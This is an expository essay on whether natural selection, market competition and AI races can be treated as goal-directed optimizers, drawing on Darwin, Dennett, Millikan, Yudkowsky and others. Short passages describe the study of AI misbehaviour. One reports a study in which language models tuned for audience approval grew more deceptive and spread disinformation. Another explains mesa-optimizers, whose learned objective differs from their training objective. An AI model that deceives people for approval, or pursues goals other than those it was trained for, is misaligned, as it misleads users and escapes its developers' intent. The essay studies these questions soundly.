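# Whether blind selection processes can be treated as optimizers with goals

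## Why evolution and competition get described as if they wanted things

People commonly describe natural selection, market competition and technological races with verbs meant for persons, although no one is in charge of these processes. Biologists write that evolution favours a trait, economists that the market punishes waste, and commentators on artificial intelligence (AI) that a race between companies demands speed at the expense of safety. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what such sentences mean. Some read them as shorthand that could always be replaced with a plain causal explanation, others as descriptions of something real in the process, and a few as literally true. The disagreement matters for AI because several arguments about its risks assume that selection or competition pushes toward certain ends, whatever the people involved intend.

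### Darwin's trouble with the word "selection"

Charles Darwin named natural selection after the work of breeders, who choose which animals to breed. Soon after he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, readers looked for someone making the choice in nature too. According to Chancellor in *Darwin's Origin of species, third edition (1861)*, many reviewers thought Darwin was implying a deity who selected. Other critics thought he meant that the animals themselves chose, and some added that plants could not undergo natural selection because they have no will.

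Darwin replied in the third edition, published in April 1861. Darwin Online's comparison of the six editions shows that the passage was new that year. He conceded that natural selection was, taken literally, a "misnomer" (in 1869 he changed this to "false term"), but pointed out that other sciences used similar language. Chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not literally choose its base, and nobody objected when an author wrote of gravity "ruling the movements of the planets". By "Nature" he meant only the combined action of many natural laws, and by laws only the sequences of events that people had observed. He considered such metaphors "almost necessary for brevity" and expected readers to forget their objections once they were a little more familiar with them.

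Darwin's comparison with gravity answers the charge that anyone who uses the word "selection" must believe in a selector. It explains less well why readers imagined one. Natural selection, unlike gravity, produces wings and eyes, which seem to be *for* something, and Darwin relied throughout his account on the example of breeders, who do choose.

Familiarity with the term had not ended the confusion by 1866, when Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, wrote to Darwin about two new misreadings. *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866* reports that an anonymous article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had charged Darwin with failing to see that natural selection needs the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser". The French philosopher Paul Janet had made much the same complaint. Wallace blamed Darwin's constant comparison with human breeding and his habit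 of personifying Nature. He urged Darwin to adopt "survival of the fittest", a phrase the philosopher Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864, which does not suggest a chooser. Wallace also thought the older term was an inaccurate metaphor, because Nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". He admitted in the same letter that he was very apt to personify nature himself.

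Three days later, Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July [1866]*, replied that he liked Spencer's phrase but that it had the great drawback that it "cannot be used as a substantive governing a verb". This grammatical objection is a fair account of where the trouble comes from. A writer who explains how the wing arose wants a subject for the verb "shaped", and whatever noun fills that place will sound a little like a maker. Darwin kept "natural selection" and put both terms in the chapter's heading from the fifth edition of 1869 onward. Spencer's phrase was also misread. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* recounts that in 1871 James Martineau took it to mean survival of the better, and Spencer had to defend his wording.

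Wallace's more important point, beyond the choice of term, was that Darwin had used "natural selection" in two senses, for the survival of some variants rather than others and for the change that this survival produces over time. Darwin called the criticism unanswerable. Few people would see a purpose in the survival itself, which is a matter of births and deaths, but in hindsight the accumulated change resembles the pursuit of a goal.

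### What a selection process requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, where a type's fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies it leaves). Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin argued that the population will change while these conditions hold.

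The third condition is slightly too strong, because it is enough for the trait to be heritable, even if fitness is not. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording, from 1980, requires only that the trait be heritable.

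One of Lewontin's examples shows that a very simple system can meet the conditions. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the chemical building blocks of RNA into a tube with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In one experiment, the tube also held a substance that hinders copying. The original RNA then took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Both doubled every minute without the substance.

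The rest is arithmetic. If *r* is the ratio of mutant to original molecules, then after *t* minutes

r(t) = r(0) × 2^(t/2.0 − t/4.1),

so the ratio doubles about every 3.9 minutes for as long as the supplies last. A mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand draws level after some 39 minutes and makes up nearly 98 percent of the tube after an hour. The average rate of copying in the tube rises too, from about 0.24 doublings a minute toward 0.5. Someone who saw only the start and the end might well say that the RNA had found a way around the obstacle. What happened is that one kind of molecule doubled faster than another.

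Lewontin stressed that the scheme is general. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would work as well as genes, and it applies in principle to molecules, cells, populations, species and whole communities. This generality lets people speak of selection among firms or AI systems. Lewontin also gave a warning that people who borrow the scheme seldom repeat. In 1970, there was a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct evidence for it.

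The three conditions also don't determine whether anyone is choosing in a given case, which is the question Darwin's critics raised. Wallace was right that selection needs no chooser, but the conditions don't rule one out. A dog breeder's kennel meets them as fully as a forest does, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't see the division between natural and artificial selection as theoretically important within biology.

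Because selection is so general, several selection processes can act on the same animals at once and favor different outcomes, which makes it hard to say what evolution wants. Lewontin describes gene variants in the house mouse that end up in more than half of the successful sperm of males carrying one copy. Such a variant spreads among sperm but loses ground among mice, because animals with two copies die or are sterile. It also loses ground among populations, because a small population dies out if every mouse in it has two copies of a variant that causes sterility. "Evolution wants this gene to spread" is therefore true of selection among sperm but false of selection among mice, and there seems to be no reason to treat either process as showing what evolution really wants.

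### What "blind" means

Writers who deny that evolution has purposes usually call it blind. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2009) distinguishes at least three meanings of the word.

In biology, "blind" means that variation is undirected, so new variants do not arise because they would be useful. Kronfeldner gives a formal test, taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let A and a be two versions of a gene, u the probability that A mutates into a, v the probability of the reverse, and w the fitness of each version. Mutation is directed if u > v *because* w(a) > w(A). A difference in mutation rates is not enough. Ultraviolet light can make some mutations much more common than others, and the useful ones may happen to be among them, but the process is still blind as long as their usefulness plays no part in causing them.

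Variation can therefore be undirected even if some variants are more likely than others. Undirected variation also differs from what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "blind" when critics pressed him about human creativity. He fell back on using the word for ideas that are unjustified when they first occur, meaning that nobody yet knows whether they will work. Almost every invention is blind in that sense, but few are in the biologists' sense, because an engineer who is trying to solve a problem is more likely to have ideas that help solve it. Someone who calls markets blind could mean either, but only Campbell's sense fits a company that designs a product in order to sell it.

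A process as a whole is blind only if its variation is undirected and nothing in it represents a future outcome. The RNA tube meets both conditions. A breeding programme fails the second, even if every mutation is undirected, because the breeder has in mind the animal she wants.

Some definitions of selection, including one that Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin published in 1999, require variation to be random. By definition, this keeps teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, out of the production of variants. Godfrey-Smith would drop the requirement. He argues that selection can act on variants that arise because they are useful, though it may then explain less of the result, since part of the fit existed before any sorting began. His approach has the advantage of separating the claim that a process is selection from the claim that it is blind. An industry may be a selection process,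 in that some firms grow, others fail, and firms' ways of working persist, without being a blind one.

### Moloch

The best-known personification of competition among people is Moloch. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the name from the biblical god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children, through Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", to the blogger Scott Alexander's July 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander describes competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A sect that drops art for foraging then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art, although no rat wanted that outcome.

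The rats are a case of selection, but the essay also includes examples such as the prisoner's dilemma and an arms race between two governments, in which nothing has to reproduce or die out. Each side picks its best reply to what it expects the other to do, and together the replies leave both worse off. Governments can end an arms race with an agreement that changes what each expects of the other, but changing expectations has no effect on selection among molecules in a tube. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin notes that it occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. The slower strain's share shrinks while its numbers keep rising. By contrast, Alexander's artistic rats disappear altogether because the island can feed only a limited number.

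Alexander explained in the essay why he personified the system. Nobody literally believes in the demon, he wrote, but picturing one "throws into relief" how far the system falls short of being an agent. Darwin had defended his metaphor as a convenience, whereas Alexander used his to show that no agent is there. The reader looks for whoever wants the result, finds nobody, and sees that a state of affairs everyone hates can persist without anyone intending it. Later in the essay, however, Alexander describes Moloch and its kin as rulers of the universe who want humanity dead and whom a friendly superintelligence might kill. Readers who remember those passages better than the caveat will come away believing that the system is an agent, much as Darwin's readers did with Nature.

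AI researchers have since used the name too. In a 2025 paper called "Moloch's Bargain", reported by Language Log, Batu El and James Zou optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The finding is about what happens to honesty when training rewards approval, and it doesn't depend on the name Moloch.

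### Optimizers, agents and three separate questions

Much of the argument depends on how a few words are defined. An *optimizer* is a system that reliably moves things toward states that rank high on some measure. On a generous reading, the RNA tube qualifies, with average copying speed as the measure. Some writers would disagree because they reserve the word for systems that represent the measure internally, as a chess program represents the value of a position. A process's *maximand* is the quantity it supposedly maximizes. The usual candidates are profit for a firm and mean fitness (the average fitness across a population) for evolution.

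An *agent* also chooses actions for their expected effects, and would choose differently if those effects changed. Suppose a chemist plans to remove the copying inhibitor at noon and, at the same moment, add a poison that destroys only the resistant mutant. Until noon, the mutant will keep gaining on the original at the same rate. But a breeder who learned that buyers would soon refuse long-eared rabbits would stop breeding for long ears that day.

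The phrase "evolution wants X" raises three questions: whether the process optimizes, meaning that it reliably raises some quantity; whether it has goals in the sense that an agent does; and whether talking as though it had goals helps people understand or predict it. Answering one does not settle the others. Darwin and Wallace both denied that selection has goals, but Darwin thought such talk was useful and Wallace thought it was harmful. The first question is partly a matter of mathematics and measurement, and a population can fail to optimize even where it seems natural to describe it as having goals.

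There are four main views on whether selection has goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that talk of goals describes real patterns, so there are reasons for an organism's traits even though nobody ever had those reasons in mind. A second view is that selection optimizes, sometimes powerfully, but is not an agent, and that people who treat it as one will predict it badly. The philosopher Nick Land makes the strongest claim, that the process is itself a mind. The fourth view is that selection has no goals of any kind, and that people who attribute goals to it for convenience end up reasoning from them as if they were facts.

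## Dennett's view that evolution has reasons nobody holds

Dennett's defence of goal language begins with three ways people predict what a thing will do, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, they work it out from the thing's makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, they assume that the thing has a function and will perform it, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*, they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

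The design and intentional stances assume more than the physical stance, but they also allow more inferences. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, an unpublished draft by the philosopher Christopher von Bülow (2014), gives the example of an archaeologist who digs up the head of a hammer. She can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole in the head, because the two must have fitted together. From physics alone, she could infer almost nothing about the handle. But the assumptions can fail. A cracked hammer may not work as designed, and a driver who wants to stop may press the clutch by mistake. To predict what happens then, one has to look at how the thing works.

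### One object seen from all three stances

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrates the stances with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and for any other number it is off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so an observer who takes the physical stance can predict every future state without error.

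Some groups of cells behave distinctively enough to have names. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears a little further along a diagonal after four ticks. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its own shape. People who talk about gliders and eaters have moved to the design stance. They can quickly predict what a large arrangement will do, provided stray debris doesn't break the parts.

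In principle, such parts are enough to build a general-purpose computer. One that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen some three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Suppose this computer runs a chess program and plays against itself. Someone who knows only the rule must calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to find out what happens next. Someone who knows the program can follow the machine's symbols and states, which is still the design stance. Someone who knows that it is playing chess can predict the next move by looking for White's best one. This prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly, but it takes so little work that the occasional error hardly matters.

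### When a pattern is real

The chess description is useful, but it might not capture anything real. Dennett's answer draws on information theory. He describes a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black squares. Random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule with a list of exceptions often takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

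The saving depends on the noise. If noise flips each dot with probability *p*, then saying which dots have flipped takes, on average, at least

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the rule itself adds a few more. With 1 percent noise the exceptions cost about 73 bits, and with 25 percent about 730, which still leaves a modest saving. At 50 percent, the cost is the full 900 and the pattern has gone, even if the same program drew the picture.

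People who want a prediction seldom need every dot. Dennett imagines an observer who bets on the next dot using the simple rule and accepts some losses. A second observer, who has found some order in what the first treats as noise, loses less often but has to calculate more. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the calculation takes. Astrology fails this test because, as Dennett remarks, people have made money by selling its patterns but never by betting on them. A description from a higher stance is therefore justified if it predicts well with much less effort than the physical one. Von Bülow gives an example that fails this standard, an oxygen atom "eager" to complete its electron shell, since a chemist loses almost nothing by dropping the eagerness.

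The criterion doesn't require anything inside the system to contain the pattern. Birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that no bird represents. Wings that worked better lasted, and Dennett thinks many regularities of thought and behaviour have a similar origin. This allows him to speak of reasons where nobody has done any reasoning.

### The bird that feigns a broken wing

Some birds that nest on the ground react to an approaching predator by fluttering away as if they had a broken wing. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, wrote out the reasoning that would justify this from the bird's point of view. In substance it runs:

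1. I nest close to the ground, and I can't protect my chicks from a predator that finds them.
2. This predator will probably find them soon unless I distract it.
3. Its wish to eat me could distract it, but only if it thought it had a reasonable chance of catching me.
4. It would think so if it had evidence that I could no longer fly.
5. I can give it that evidence by pretending to have a broken wing.

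The display is instinctive, and no bird goes through these steps, which include a belief about what the predator believes and a plan for changing it. Still, the steps explain why the display exists. Over many generations, birds that behaved this way lost fewer chicks because the display fooled predators. To understand the behaviour, a biologist has to pick out this power to deceive from everything that happened to the species' ancestors.

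Dennett asks who recognized this reason if neither the bird nor its ancestors did. He answers, as von Bülow quotes him, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*.

A proposed free-floating rationale can still be wrong. If step 3 is right, the display should draw off predators that eat adult birds but not animals that don't. If predators regularly ignored the fluttering bird and went straight to the nest, biologists would have to look for a different reason.

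### Why Dennett treats evolution itself this way

Dennett attributes reasons to natural selection as well as to organisms, rather than treating selection as mere sorting. He does so on two grounds, one from biology and one from the philosophy of mind.

Dennett's biological reason depends on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. A heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic sound. Animals inherited the two together, so there was selection of both, but there was selection for pumping alone because only pumping helped them survive. Biologists rely on this difference when they say that hearts are for pumping. Dennett compares it to a person choosing something for one feature and not another. He writes that natural selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another without representing the choice or the reasons. Biologists could describe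 the process without such language, but Dennett says their account would be cumbersome and full of unwanted detail, and would miss a pattern that supports predictions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan quotes this passage in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*.

The other reason concerns *intentionality*, the way thoughts and words are about things. Many philosophers hold that a machine's states are about something only because people use the machine for a purpose, whereas human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett agrees with them about the machine. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) returns to his example of a vending machine that tests coins. Nothing in the mechanism settles whether accepting a certain metal disc is an error, because that depends on what the machine's users want from it. If they ship it to a country where a local coin has the same size and weight as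 the original, accepting that coin is no longer a mistake.

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to hibernate for several centuries and builds a robot to protect her body. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. On the usual view, its goals would still be borrowed from its builder, however clever it was. Dennett argues that people are in the same position, since natural selection built them as "survival machines" for their genes. He concludes that human intentionality also derives from natural selection, which he calls a "blind and unrepresenting source". Selection's own intentionality is original only in the sense that it doesn't derive from anything else.

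Natural selection left no plans to consult, so Dennett thinks that if two accounts of what an organ is for fit the evidence equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. He says the same about what people's thoughts mean.

### Millikan's objection: design comes first

Millikan also thinks natural selection is essential to understanding minds, but she denies that anyone needs the intentional stance to understand natural selection. She considers the design stance more basic.

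She arrives at this by asking why a few sensible actions are grounds for expecting more. Suppose someone can see only a corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks there match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. The viewer has no reason to expect the other marks to match the rest of the city without taking the sheet to be a map, which someone drew to match. Similarly, a run of rational behaviour could be a coincidence. It supports predictions only if something, in this case natural selection, has shaped the animal to behave rationally. The intentional stance therefore depends on a belief about design, even if the person who takes it never thinks about evolution.

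Good design doesn't require intelligence. Tortoises are not very smart, but growing a shell and pulling in their heads is an excellent way for them to stay alive. Millikan makes a similar point about nature as a whole, where she finds many products that look designed but nothing that resembles belief or inference. Saying that nature wanted an animal to see and believed that certain principles of optics would make this possible adds nothing to the optical explanation, and the same kind of statement could be made about any organ.

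Dennett and Millikan disagree about how definite nature's purposes are. Dennett's doubts about meaning go back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that the meaning of a sentence depends on many others, so an interpreter can change the reading of one sentence and compensate by changing the readings of others. Millikan replies that nature has no network of beliefs in which an interpreter could make such adjustments. In her view, what a trait is for depends on which of its effects helped earlier animals to reproduce, and missing evidence about that history doesn't make the history itself indefinite.

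Millikan allows for some unclear cases. The peacock's tail seems to be a compromise between flying and attracting mates. When a signal from a frog's eye makes its tongue flick, it is vague whether the signal is about a fly, food or certain proteins, and she doubts that any principle could remove the vagueness. The signal is not about a dark speck, though, because specks as such never helped frogs leave descendants. She thinks these cases don't make nature's other purposes unclear.

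Dennett can grant much of this. He never held that nature represents anything, so he loses little by conceding that it has no beliefs. He can also point out that biologists infer selection *for* a trait, rather than observe it, by assuming that the trait is a good solution to some problem. In 1993 he complained that his critics played down how much such idealizing assumptions matter. He describes biologists' work fairly, but this doesn't answer Millikan's point about history. If predators that chased the fluttering bird did miss the nest, and the display spread for that reason, then it is for deceiving predators, whether or not anyone ever works that out. Dennett's argument is stronger in cases like the frog's, where even a complete history might leave several descriptions of the function equally good.

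### Von Bülow's objection and the selection stance

Von Bülow asks what the word "belief" adds when people apply it to Mother Nature. A belief is useful in explaining behaviour partly because it can be false. For example, a man walks to the shop because he wrongly thinks it is open. Mother Nature could be said to "believe" that good eyesight helps a population if keener-sighted animals leave more offspring. That belief would be false if they did so only by luck, say because lightning struck the others. Luck can favour a handful of individuals, but hardly thousands over many generations. So nobody needs to explain an established trait by saying that Mother Nature wrongly thought it useful. The trait's actual usefulness explains it, and attributing a belief to Mother Nature adds nothing to the explanation.

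Dennett could reply that a trait that has outlived its use looks rather like a mistaken belief. He wrote in 1993 that adaptive mechanisms "lag slightly behind reality". Birds on an island, for example, might go on feigning broken wings for a while after the last predator had died out. But the earlier predators and inheritance completely explain this behavior. And an agent with an outdated belief might correct it on hearing the truth, whereas the display would fade only if birds without it left more offspring.

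Von Bülow's other objection is that selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and it is hard to think of a single goal that would make both rational. Dennett can answer that each population needs its own account, and von Bülow agrees that this is probably what Dennett has in mind. But "Mother Nature" then stands for many processes that often work against one another, rather than one agent with a plan.

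Von Bülow argues that the design stance doesn't suit selection much better. Nobody designed the process, and one can't infer one part of it from another as the archaeologist inferred the handle. If calling the process designed means only that it regularly has a certain effect, everything with regular effects is designed. He therefore proposes a simpler *selection stance*, between the physical stance and the design stance. An observer who takes it assumes only that a process keeps favouring things with more of some quality, so that they become more common in the long run. For evolution, that quality is skill at reproducing. He suggests that the same stance would fit computer programs that breed solutions to a problem, the immune system's sorting of antibodies, and learning by reward and punishment.

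The bird's reasoning then becomes a chain of facts. Losing chicks lowers reproductive success, luring a predator away saves chicks, looking like easy prey lures predators, and a wing that seems broken makes a bird look like easy prey. These facts were enough for the display to spread without anyone believing them. Von Bülow concedes that the selection stance alone can't reveal such connections, since understanding why a limping bird attracts a fox still requires thinking about what foxes want and believe. He says the higher stances are needed to explain the animals, but not the selection process.

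He has no formal version of the proposal, isn't sure whether it is a stance or just an abstract theory of selection, and calls his arguments "at best persuasive, not compelling". But Dennett's own criterion supports him. In the chess example, the intentional stance saved a huge amount of work, even compared with following the program. "Mother Nature recognized that the display deceives predators" saves almost nothing compared with "the display spread because it deceives predators". And if a pattern can be real whether or not anyone can describe it, then a reason can be real even if no one, not even a figurative agent, appreciates it. Dennett can keep his free-floating rationales and stop appealing to Mother Nature, as he partly does already when he says that nobody holds the reasons. Other critics go further. Jerry Fodor came to reject the idea of selection *for* a trait, and Godfrey-Smith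 and Samir Okasha have each warned against treating selection as an agent.

### What the view allows people to infer

Dennett's view works best for traits that selection has already shaped. A biologist who sees the broken-wing display can work out what it is for, predict when birds will perform it and check whether it fools predators. A palaeontologist can reason from one fossil bone to the rest of the animal, much as the archaeologist did with her hammer.

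Dennett acknowledges that predicting what selection will produce next is much harder. His 1993 paper replies in part to the philosopher Jon Ringen, who had discussed snails castrated by a parasitic worm. Ringen thought that principles of optimal design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett answered that they may or may not, since there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight." If they don't, the parasites may wipe out both the snails and themselves, or the two may continue in a half-stable cycle. Selection only filters, so we can predict only that a useful variant will spread *if* it appears.

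Dennett played down the contrast with human designers, arguing that dull engineers also adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them. But even a dull engineer can reject a bridge on paper because she expects it to fall down. Similarly, the chess computer's next move was predictable because a program that plays well compares positions that haven't yet arisen. Selection in a population of birds can act only on variants that already exist. The five steps explain why one species feigns a broken wing, but they don't show that another ground-nesting species, with the same predators and just as much to gain, will ever do the same.

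## The view that selection optimizes without being an agent

Dennett attributed reasons to Mother Nature but added that nobody holds them. A second view leaves out Mother Nature and holds that selection produces eyes and wings that chance alone would almost never produce, though nothing in the process plans or cares about the result. *An Alien God* (2007), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known statement of this view.

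### Yudkowsky's alien god

Selection improves both predators and their prey, as von Bülow also noted, whereas nobody would build a toaster oven with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. Yudkowsky explains the conflict by arguing that each breeding population has its own evolution, and that no process weighs the interests of foxes against those of rabbits.

Evolution also has no foresight. In the human eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass back through the retina to reach the brain. Some other animals evolved retinas with the nerves behind the cells. An engineer could correct the human eye by moving the cells and the nerves together, but no single mutation would do both. An animal with only half of the change would be blind and would probably leave no offspring, so the first mutation would be lost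 before the second could occur.

Evolution also doesn't act for the good of the organisms it produces. Old elephants starve after losing their last set of teeth, and as Yudkowsky puts it, "There's no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system." These elephants won't breed again, so a painless death wouldn't reduce the number of genes they pass on. That argument might persuade a person to give them one. But a gene that eased an elephant's death would leave no more copies than its rivals, so selection wouldn't favor it.

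Yudkowsky thinks many people who don't believe in a designer still make predictions as if there were one. They think of an improvement, find an argument that it wouldn't harm reproduction, and expect evolution to supply it. An engineer would have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone short of vitamins. But calories were reliably scarce for early humans, so genes for loving calories spread, and people still love them when they have too many. He quotes the biologist George Williams, who observed that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of passers-by. Evolutionary theory rules this out, since a rattle can spread only if it leads to more copies of the genes that build it.

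Yudkowsky also insists that evolution is more than chance. Mutations are random, but some genes are correlated with how often their carriers reproduce, and over millions of years this correlation has powerful effects. He considers evolution closer to a god than to pure randomness, and compares it to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's stories. *evolution as alien god*, a text on LessWrong, explains that people who can recite that evolution has no mind still picture a helpful spirit, so it may work better to ask what sort of god would behave as evolution does. Alexander used Moloch in much the same way, with the same risk. Yudkowsky ends by saying that he likes having a creator he can outwit, although evolution has no mind.

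### Measuring optimization in bits

A year later, Yudkowsky suggested how to measure the distance from chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with all the outcomes that could have occurred and ranks them from worst to best. If *P* is the probability that a random pick would do at least as well as the actual outcome, then

optimization power = log₂(1/P) bits.

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 therefore shows 10 bits of optimization, and one in the best millionth shows about 20.

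The observer has to supply the ranking. A stretch of RNA five letters long has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, because each letter can be one of four. Suppose one sequence copies faster than all the others and takes over the tube. If the observer ranks the sequences by speed, selection has shown 10 bits of optimization. If she ranks them by slowness, the chemistry is the same, but every sequence is at least as good as the winner, so *P* is 1 and the power is zero.

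She also has to decide what counts as chance. The figure of 10 bits assumes that all sequences are equally likely, but if copying errors alone would produce the winner one time in sixteen, the figure falls to 4 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, objects that "random try" is unclear. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicit by assuming a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. Selection has no agent, so the natural default is probably mutation without differences in survival.

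If any ranking of outcomes were allowed, every process would count as a superb optimizer. As *Defining optimization* points out, one could always claim that a system was aiming at exactly what happened. Yudkowsky answers that a ranking must help predict later events. Knowing what a process favours, and how strongly, should shorten the description of those events by more than the length added by stating this. He adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails this second condition, because saying that it always lands heads is a better description than saying that it wants to.

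This is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, and it limits which rankings an observer can choose. Ranking traits by how many copies they leave helps a biologist predict which will spread, while ranking them by the good of the species misleads her. In Spiegelman's tube, though, the two doubling times already predict everything, so describing the process as optimization adds nothing. Sometimes no ranking exists, because one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky describes this case in *Optimization* (2008) and doesn't count a population that goes round such a cycle as optimizing.

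The number of bits doesn't measure how much work went into a result, and checking every possibility can score as well as insight. Yudkowsky therefore measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid because it has used vastly more time and material than human engineers, even though they couldn't build a butterfly. He says "optimization process" rather than "optimizer" partly to include natural selection. The phrase also suits other work without a single author, such as a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science to produce.

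### A search with a written objective

Some AI researchers use a stricter definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A system's behaviour therefore doesn't settle whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching.

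Evolution meets at most half of this definition. It tries out many variants, which is at least similar to a search, but it has no explicit objective, and nothing ever scored the resistant RNA molecule.

The same paper nevertheless uses evolution to illustrate its main idea. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that trains an AI system the *base optimizer*. If the trained system itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimizer, and it selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which includes an organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction. Human brains are the mesa-optimizers, and people who decide not to have children are pursuing goals other than spreading their genes.

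Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that this is only an evocative analogy and that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One weakness is that their definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. A training program calculates a score from a formula that its programmers chose, whereas fitness is a biologist's summary of births and deaths. This difference doesn't matter if the analogy is only meant to show that sorting things by one criterion can produce something with a different goal. But saying that childless people have betrayed evolution assumes that evolution has an aim of its own.

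### Arriving at the same place from many starts

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, and that continues to do so when disturbed. This definition leaves aside the question of what is doing the optimizing. His simplest example is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess *x* to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with another positive number halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer.

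A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. Colliding billiard balls don't, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint also excludes the bottle cap. It keeps water inside the bottle but can't bring spilled water back, so it has at least as many target states as starting states.

Spiegelman's tube meets this definition as long as it has the materials for copying RNA. Any mixture that contains some of the resistant mutant will end up consisting almost entirely of mutants. If the chemist then adds a large amount of the original RNA, the mutant will take over again. If she removes every mutant, the tube leaves the basin, at least until a copying error produces another mutant.

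The definition is harder to apply to life as a whole. Flint mentions "the optimizing system of life on Earth" in passing without naming its target, and it is disputed whether selection in general has a fixed target. An observer would have to choose the target, the boundary of the system, which disturbances count and how long to wait.

Flint's account helps explain how there could be optimization without an optimizer. In some optimizing systems, one part acts on another, as when a robot moves a vase. Other systems, such as a tree, have no such division. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers from lost branches, but no part of it is the optimizer. Flint considers whether natural selection might be the tree's optimizer and rejects the idea, because selection explains how such a tree came to exist but doesn't drive its growth. A population of birds under selection seems to have no separate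 optimizer either, since the birds that vary and breed are also what changes.

However, Flint's definition is broad. A reviewer commenting under the essay points out that it essentially describes what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer argues that agency also requires learning, meaning that an agent can steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer warns, a theory of dangerous optimizers would also have to cover bacteria and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. Selection can still count as optimization despite this objection, but meeting Flint's definition is weak evidence of a mind, since the ball in the valley also meets it.

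### Trying many candidates or steering one course

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two activities, selection and control. In selection, a process repeatedly generates a candidate and evaluates it, and only the final result matters. This is a broader sense of "selection" than Lewontin's, because the candidates don't have to reproduce. In control, a system must steer a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight, during which it uses its sensors to correct its path. To judge how well it did, an observer has to compare that flight with hypothetical ones.

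Demski wrote in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer leaves out most controllers. A guided missile may follow a formula without searching, and a plant achieves complicated ends without representing any target. He isn't sure that a theory of dangerous AI should ignore such systems.

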